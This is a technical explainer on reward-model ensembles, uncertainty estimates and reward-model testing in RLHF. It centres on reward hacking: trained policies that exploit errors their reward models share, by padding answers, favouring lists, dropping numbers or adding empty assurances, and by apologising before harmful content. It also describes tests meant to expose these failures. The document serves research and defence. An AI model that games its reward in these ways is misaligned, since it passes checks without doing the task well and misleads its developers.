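For response B with b = 1, the opponent moves 95% of the weight to the member that gave −0.5. This lowers the weighted average score to −0.29. Adding the 1.35 penalty for moving the weight gives an effective reward of 1.06.

When b is large, shifting the weights is expensive and the formula gives the mean. In algebraic terms, exp(−r/b) is then close to 1 − r/b, so the logarithm is close to −μ/b. When b is small, the lowest score dominates the average and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average of exp(−r/b) is exactly exp(−μ/b + s²/(2b²)), and the effective reward is

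μ − s²/(2b)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b). The example shows how the full formula and the Gaussian version compare:

| b | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.34 | −12.58 |

The two versions agree when b is large. When b is 2, they choose different responses, and when b is 0.1, the Gaussian version gives B a reward far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure themselves, using an ensemble in which eight members score a response highly and two do not. The full formula also handles response C sensibly, because raising one member's score never lowers the result.

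To avoid an extra setting, Hahami and colleagues set b equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two need not match. This default can make λ very large. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.01, for which the formula would give a λ of 50.

The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% with five members and 20% with 51. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because skewness and other finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The full formula tends to come out too high in small samples, and a single low score can dominate it when b is small.

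The paper also derives the opposite rule, b · log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the reward when ensemble members disagree. The derivation treats a response's chance of being good as proportional to exp(r/b) and averages over the uncertain reward. The theory therefore does not prove that caution is right. The argument for caution is that training pushes the policy toward responses whose reward is overestimated, but whether caution helps in practice has to be tested.

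### Comparing measures of uncertainty

A penalty for disagreement helps only if members disagree more when they are wrong. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, tested this for four methods, two of which are ensembles:

- Twenty small nonlinear heads on a frozen backbone.
- Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the final hidden state. A model trained with DPO scores each response under 20 random patterns, and the spread of the scores measures uncertainty.
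- A Bayesian linear head, which estimates how precisely the training pairs determine each of the head's weights.

The Bayesian head needs only one backbone run and no other members. For a response with hidden state h, its uncertainty is

u = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), where H = Σ d · dᵀ + λ · I

Here d is the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states in a training pair, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and the training pairs differed often in the first and rarely in the second, so H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with hidden state (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with (0, 1) has 0.5.

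Each method uses its uncertainty estimate to put an interval around the score. For the nonlinear heads, the interval extends two standard deviations each way. This gives A an interval from about 1.9 to 2.1 and B one from −0.9 to 6.9. The intervals overlap, so B's higher score does not count as a confident preference.

The study's main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Suppose a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 4 of them confidently. Its score is

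40 / (80 + 0.2 × 20) − 4 / (20 + 0.2 × 80) = 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37

Yang and colleagues trained the methods on three preference datasets, using Qwen3 backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the nonlinear heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

Both methods with frozen backbones did much better when they started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training can adapt the features. Yang and colleagues conclude that most earlier work, which started from general language models, could have done better by starting from a trained reward model. But the Skywork models had already learned from far more preference pairs, so some of this benefit comes from extra data.

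Larger models brought diminishing returns because they were more often confident when wrong. All the methods were reasonably well calibrated in most settings. However, the measure for their intervals counts an error only when the observed preference rate falls outside the predicted bounds, so a method can score well by predicting very wide intervals.

The study did not train any policies, and RewardBench contains a fixed set of responses. A method whose uncertainty estimates flag its errors on RewardBench could still give wrong scores with high confidence to text that a policy has learned to write. The results are more useful for deciding which pairs to send to human labelers than for predicting reward hacking.

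### Learning the combination

A developer can also train a small network to combine the members. In Quan (2024), *DMoERM*, a router first sends each prompt to one of five reward models, for tasks such as role-play or text creation. The chosen model has several LoRA experts, each trained on a single skill. The role-play model has six, for skills including empathy and conversational sense. A two-layer network takes the experts' internal vectors as input and outputs the final reward.

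Accuracy on held-out role-play pairs rose from 56% without the experts to 68% with the full combination. Across tasks, the system was 6 to 8 points more accurate than the alternatives, which included ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. However, its experts also learned from skill labels supplied by a commercial language model, and the ensembles did not have those labels. Differences between the experts' scores don't measure uncertainty, since a response can show empathy and still be dull. In this respect the experts resemble objective heads more than ensemble members.

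### Merging members into one model

Running several reward models on every response slows policy training, so some methods combine the models' weights instead of their scores. WARM, a 2024 method from Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models and runs only the resulting model.

For linear heads on a shared frozen backbone, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score, because the average of w_k · h equals the average weight vector times h. For whole networks, weight averaging only approximates the mean score. The members usually have to come from the same pretrained model, because separately pretrained networks may store the same feature in different neurons, and averaging them would mix unrelated features. Weight averaging therefore usually can't combine members pretrained with different seeds, which are the most diverse.

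As Hahami and colleagues note, weight averaging also loses information about how much the members disagree. With linear heads, response B would get a score of 3.0, with no sign that one member had given it −0.5. The developer can no longer take the minimum score or subtract the variance.

Fu and Xue's UMM-RM creates the ensemble members inside one network. It copies each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One shared expert processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and their combined output supplies the remaining 25%.

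After training on preference data, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters, so the finished reward model is the same size as an ordinary one. The shared expert keeps its 75% share. The other seven start with equal shares of the remaining 25%, and a short second round of training on 1,000 preference pairs adjusts those shares.

Their timing test used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

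| Reward model | Training time (hours) | Time to score a batch of 32 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar model | 1.0 | 382 |
| Experts without merging | 1.5 | 914 |
| Ensemble of four models | 4.0 | 1,544 |
| UMM-RM | 2.0 | 382 |

Fu and Xue also trained policies with PPO against each kind of reward model. Policies trained against UMM-RM with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than those trained against WARM or a four-member ensemble, whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. Their gold scores still declined after peaking, so some reward hacking remained.

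GPT-4.1 nano then compared the policies' responses. The policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained with the ensemble mean in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with ties in the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%, so the advantage over a simple average depends on the settings. The policy also showed clear reward hacking when the shared expert's weight was 10% instead of 75%.

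The reward models in these tests were weak. The ordinary TinyLlama model chose the more helpful response in only 44.6% of held-out pairs, worse than guessing. The ensemble mean reached 55.0%, and the six-expert UMM-RM reached 57.6%. A method that improves a weak model may add much less to a strong one. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their errors.

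A developer who wants both speed and a warning signal can train the policy against a merged model and keep the separate members to score a small sample of the policy's responses every few hundred steps. This takes little compute, and growing disagreement among the members would be a reason to stop and collect new labels.

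## How far ensembles prevent reward hacking

Two experiments from late 2023 led to different conclusions about how far ensembles prevent reward hacking. Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ways of combining the members' scores practically eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but cannot stop it when every member makes the same mistake. Work from 2026 mostly supports the second conclusion.

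### A test with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled which answer was better. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to approximate the rate at which human annotators disagree. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed.

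The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 sampled answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with label noise. These gains are for the largest sample size and include any decline in a single model's scores after an earlier peak, so a developer who samples sixteen answers should expect a smaller benefit.

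With noisy labels, policies trained on the ensemble mean still overoptimized, while those trained on the minimum or with a variance penalty did not. During PPO on the mean, the variance among the members' scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value, whereas with a variance penalty it rose by only about 20%. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean overoptimized because it moved towards responses that some members overrated.

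Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Combining these rules with a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy and significantly lowered its final gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move much further from its starting point before quality fell.

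The cautious rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. But that is small for a reward model today. The main PPO comparison used three seeds, and each of the other PPO results comes from only one policy seed.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels for three tasks. Two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. For each task and model size, they combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds to produce 25 reward models. The models ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

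On held-out pairs from the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the preference data determines how a reward model scores familiar text but not how it scores unfamiliar text. A developer therefore cannot use held-out accuracy to decide which of the 25 models to trust.

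Policy training made the reward models disagree more. On the Reddit task, their rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less and less as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. In best-of-n, reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the winner scored that winner higher than models from other runs did, even at the largest model size, so models from the same run shared some errors.

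Such disagreement is what an ensemble needs. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, with the largest reward models and the mean as the aggregation rule, the results were:

| Reward model | Win rate against the supervised policy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

These comparisons used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, as the evaluator. A second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model which did not use that data, also rated the pretraining ensembles higher on this task. On the assistant task, its ratings showed no significant difference in best-of-n between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single models.

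The aggregation rule mattered less than in the synthetic experiment. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. Hahami and colleagues explain that taking the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which hurts when the ensemble is small or its members are closely correlated.

In reinforcement learning, the T5 evaluator's score often fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models. It also happened in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. The PaLM 2 evaluator revealed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator did, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can make a policy look better than it is.

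### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the whole ensemble scored highly. On the assistant task, about half of the trained policy's answers were lists. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did not obviously favour them. The reward models may have learned to reward a quality that lists only appear to show, such as thoroughness.

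On the Reddit task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. The people who labeled the data had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified that preference. On the news task, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article, but it is also less informative.

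These errors survived even though the members came from different pretraining runs. A simplified example shows why combining the scores does not help. Suppose five members add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra sentence in a summary, and that in truth only the first extra sentence is useful. The usual rules then give these rewards for the extra length:

| Extra sentences | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
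|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.68 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 9.37 | 9.80 |

Every rule for combining the members' scores rewards the policy for writing longer responses. The standard deviation grows with length but stays at about 6% of the mean, so subtracting it barely changes the incentive. The members have all extrapolated the same pattern in the same direction, and nothing in their scores indicates that the pattern no longer holds.

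Eisenstein and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of ensembles. Members tend to disagree about examples near the decision boundary, where the training data doesn't make clear which response is better. Far from the training data, they can all be confident and wrong, and reinforcement learning can push a policy into that region. The same weakness may affect dropout and other uncertainty estimates that don't measure a response's distance from the training data.

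### Why the two experiments disagree

The labels probably account for much of the difference. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so any systematic bias the proxies learned from its labels would not count as an error. The flipped labels were chosen at random, and members with different seeds can fit random errors differently, which produces the disagreement that cautious rules detect. Human labels can also contain consistent tendencies, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, which every member learns.

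Training length also matters, because a policy that has not finished optimizing may not yet have exploited the errors its reward models share, and so may look safer than it would later. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient until it had roughly converged. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and KL divergence during training, mostly in runs of 3,000 steps.

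The evaluation methods also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and measured length directly. These measurements can expose a change that every model in the experiment rewards, including a gold model that makes the same errors as its proxies.

The two results are compatible because they concern different types of error. Ensembles with cautious rules work well against errors that differ between members, including those caused by random label noise, but they offer little protection when the labels are biased or the members all extrapolate in the same way.

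### Weighting policy updates by uncertainty

Some 2026 proposals use uncertainty to adjust the policy update itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward's influence when ensemble members disagree or when human annotators rated similar behaviour very differently. Disagreement among annotators can identify questions that divide people, but it would not reveal a bias they share, because their ratings would then agree.

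Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a range of possible scores. They use held-out ratings to adjust the width of the range so that it contains the true rating about 90% of the time. During GRPO, a wide range reduces the size of a response's advantage. The weight on response i is:

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of i)

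The noise variance comes from the width of the response's range. The signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. If the signal variance is 4, a response keeps 80% of its advantage when its noise variance is 1 and 10% when it is 36.

Their example is a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20, a good short answer scores 8, and the group averages 9. Standard GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15. The weighting can shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero, but the method still compares every score with the unweighted average of 9, so the good answer's advantage stays negative. The weighting also never turns a positive advantage negative. Subtracting a penalty from the reward can, which means it can teach the policy to avoid a doubtful response rather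 than just learn it more slowly.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they train no policies in their experiments. They measure how well each method predicts ratings for the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty under that method. The new model explained 54.3% of the variation in those ratings on HelpSteer and 79.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 39.5% and 63.2% for an ensemble. These results are evidence that the new model estimates uncertainty better on familiar data. Pan and colleagues leave tests in online RLHF to future work and warn that the estimates may become unreliable if the policy's responses move far from the data used to set the ranges.

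### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that reinforcement learning is less safe when it starts from a policy that has stayed close to familiar text, which is surprising if reward models fail on unfamiliar text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on UltraFeedback, using DPO at three values of β. By conservative training, they mean using a higher β, which keeps the policy closer to its original model. They then continued with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the mean score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, with no deduction for disagreement between them.

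Their measure of damage takes the growth in reward, subtracts the growth in accuracy, and adds up the result over the steps where it is positive:

| DPO β | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of responses, which leaves the policy in a region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. Their measurements give this explanation little support. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The paper's proof also shows that entropy rises with β, although the proposition it is meant to prove is that entropy falls. The most conservative policy's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data.

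The damage measure divides reward and accuracy by their values at the start of training, so a starting value near zero can make the ratio enormous. For the least conservative policy, the difference between the rescaled values reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was near zero. The total damage score ignores negative differences, so this policy could score low partly because of the rescaling.

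The results table has no error bars, and three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. A higher β also strengthened the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment did not vary the offline training alone. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a conservative start is always safer, but it is too weak to guide the choice of β. It also does not test the cautious rules from the 2023 experiments, because the policy trained on a plain mean.

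### Evaluators from different model families

Ensemble members from different model families should share fewer errors than members that differ only by seed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested such a group during policy training, using prompted language models instead of trained reward models. Each evaluator read a solution to a GSM8K problem and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Because the problems have known answers, they could measure true accuracy without a gold model.

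A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90% when it was trained with itself as the only evaluator. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that this answer was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and one frozen model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed eventually. The policy had found wording that most of the evaluators accepted.

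This average was already fairly cautious because it used logarithms. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.74, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.18. A single very low probability would therefore have sharply reduced the policy's reward. The result comes from one task and from evaluators that had not been trained to judge answers, so a group of strong reward models might resist reward hacking for longer.

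Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection correlated members can give. As with the correlated objective heads described earlier, averaging helps less as the correlation rises. If the errors of J members each have variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ, the error in the mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

The rest of σ² appears as expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their mean. For five members with σ² = 1:

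| Correlation between errors | Error variance left in the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members | Limit on average overrating in best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 2.53 |

The last column gives the limit √(2v · log n), where v is the variance left in the ensemble's mean and n is the number of samples. The limit holds if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. It is 2.63 for a single member, and five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower it by less than a quarter. The members disagree least in the bottom row, where the ensemble gives the least protection, so a developer who takes agreement as a sign of safety could be most confident in the worst case.

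In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge. They show that random errors in a reference judge look exactly like an error shared by every evaluator.

In a second audit, five judges scored solutions to GSM8K problems with known answers. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct one on 10.0% of 120 test problems. Using the minimum score and penalizing disagreement each gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Ensembles of five beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so the ensembles failed to select a correct solution for most of the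 problems that had one. Only about 3% of the model's solutions were correct, and a stronger model could give different results.

### Checking against known answers

Afrin and Shihab prove that changing how an ensemble combines its members' scores cannot fully prevent reward hacking. Suppose all five members of an ensemble score an answer 3 points higher with headings than without them. Either the headings make the answer 3 points better, or every member overrates headings by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs information from outside the ensemble to tell them apart.

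Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems can be enough to keep accuracy from falling much. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few known answers were needed. Persuasive wording that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator has the right answer and its probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution is 0.001 instead of 0.90, the reward is 6.8 lower. This loss outweighs about 70 of the small gains. A reward with a fixed lower limit might need more known answers to have the same effect.

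Mathematics problems have an easy outside reference, because a program can check the result. For open-ended requests, a separate model may be an unreliable reference. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Having people judge the policy's current responses is a more direct check, though it takes more time and people can be biased too.

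## Testing a reward model before and during policy training

Checking a reward model against a thousand stored pairs takes minutes, while a policy run with human judges can take weeks, so a developer can save time by running the faster tests first. These are accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration, edits that change one feature of a response, and best-of-n with growing n. The last test is a short policy run, scored by an independent evaluator and by people.

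The sequence works for all four designs if the developer tests the reward the policy will receive. For an ensemble that uses the minimum of its members' scores, for example, this means testing that minimum as well as each member's score.

### Held-out accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model ranks the human-preferred response higher. A scalar head scores both responses, and a pairwise judge compares them in both orders. Each objective head needs test pairs labelled for its own objective, while the combined reward needs pairs labelled for overall preference. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 72%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

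The test pairs should include responses from the policy the developer is about to train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained on stored UltraFeedback responses with one trained on the starting policy's own responses. The first was right on 76.2% of stored pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs, while the second was right on 63.0% of stored pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. A test on stored pairs alone would have favoured the first model, which was worse at judging the policy's responses.

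Calibration measures whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error, a developer groups the pairs by the model's confidence in its choice. For each group, the developer takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in group b and N is the total. Suppose 1,000 pairs fall into three groups:

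| Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.073. This model is overconfident, especially about large score gaps. Halving every score gap would lower its confidence from 0.93 to 0.78 and from 0.70 to 0.60. This would nearly remove the error without changing any ranking. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies' scores in a similar way, choosing the factor that gave the lowest loss on validation data.

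The developer needs to average a pairwise judge's probabilities over both response orders before this test. For a head trained on ratings, the developer can compare predicted and actual ratings instead. For an ensemble, the mean is a better score to check than the minimum, which is not meant to produce probabilities.

### RewardBench 2

Developers often compare reward models on a public benchmark before collecting their own test pairs. The original *RewardBench* (2024), which tests models on single pairs of responses, became a poor predictor of usefulness as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

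Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives results from the paper for the best model it lists, a scalar head, and for a general language model used as a judge:

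| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfil | 96.7 | 88.1 |
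| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the correct answers red and green score 3.0 and 2.4, and the wrong answer brown scores 1.9. The order is right, but the gap between red and green (0.6) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.5). A policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green.

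The average gives each domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. In the safety items, the right response is always the one that declines, so a reward model that favours refusals everywhere would score well on them, as the harmlessness model in the study by Tanwar and Atanasova might.

A judge's score also depends on how it is tested. Malik and colleagues tested each judge two ways, having it either pick the best of four responses or rate each one separately, and reported the better result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and shows judges the four responses in shuffled order, so its averages are not comparable with those from the full benchmark.

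### What the benchmark predicts

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. Picking from 16 samples is light optimisation, so this result is weak evidence of how well the benchmark predicts performance under stronger optimisation.

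The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model that averaged 54.1 on their tests. These are some of the results:

| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
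| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, although it was the best of these at picking a response from 16 samples. Another reward model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but raised the policy's average by 6 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to lineage, since their PPO runs worked best when the reward model came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Among such reward models, those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 produced roughly equal ones.

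These PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show whether the policy got worse afterwards. Still, the paper's practical advice is sound. It recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own family, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. If the variance is low, the policy gets almost the same reward whatever it writes, so it has little to learn from.

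Suppose a policy writes each of three responses with probability 1/3, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model P ranks all three pairs correctly. Model Q puts C above B, so its accuracy is only 67%. For a policy with one adjustable weight per response, a small step of plain policy gradient raises the expected true quality in proportion to

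Σ π² · (r − average r) · (q − average q)

where π is a response's probability, r its reward and q its true quality. The sum is 0.0022 for Model P and 0.044 for Model Q, so the less accurate model improves the policy 20 times as fast. If training continued for long enough, Model P would still lead to the best response, A, and so would Model Q. A model that wrongly put B first would quickly teach the policy the wrong answer.

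Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, if the second rarely writes the responses that the model scores differently.

One experiment tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a policy better, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward model was a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but had smaller gaps between scores, so its accuracy was 100% but its reward variance was only 0.111. Another, trained on the policy's own responses, had an accuracy of 66.0% and a variance of 0.630, and it raised the true reward significantly faster. For the first couple of epochs, training on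 a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, but only a handful of reward models were tested, including the artificial one. High variance is not enough on its own either. In a test of public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

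Before a policy run, a developer can sample about 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and compare how much each model's scores vary within prompts. Rescaling corrects for a model whose scores are compressed on every prompt. GRPO rescales each prompt's scores separately, which would remove Model P's disadvantage in the example but can also magnify trivial differences.

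### Edits that change one feature

Controlled edits test whether a reward model responds to a feature that should not matter by changing that feature in a response while keeping the content the same. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite preferred responses in a different style while preserving their facts. They also tested reward models on rewrites that were longer or drifted slightly off topic.

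| Edit | Design it mainly tests | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Add sentences that repeat earlier points | Scalar head, ensemble | The score rises with each repetition, and all ensemble members agree |
| Turn the same sentences into a list | Ensemble, pairwise judge | Every member scores the list higher, or the judge consistently picks it |
| Remove "probably" and "I think" from a wrong answer | Correctness or honesty head | The head's score rises although the answer is still wrong |
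| Swap the order of two responses | Pairwise judge | The verdict changes |
| Reword a safe, useful answer so that it sounds like a refusal | Harmlessness head and the rule that combines scores | The harmlessness score rises enough to raise the total reward |

Padding and lists are good tests for ensembles because Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles whose members all rewarded them. A scalar head can't fail the order test because it scores one response at a time. The confidence edit should use wrong answers, since removing needless doubt can improve a correct one.

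For the refusal edit, suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The edited answer adds "I'm sorry, I can't help with anything harmful" before the same instructions. If this raises the reward, the policy may learn to apologise to harmless users. The reverse edit puts the same apology before a dangerous answer. If that raises the reward, the policy can learn to apologise and then give the dangerous information anyway.

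The size of the score change matters as well as its direction. If padding raises a Bradley-Terry score by 0.4, the model gives the padded version a 60% chance of being preferred to the original. If the average gap between chosen and rejected responses is 0.8, padding raises the score half as much as a typical real improvement.

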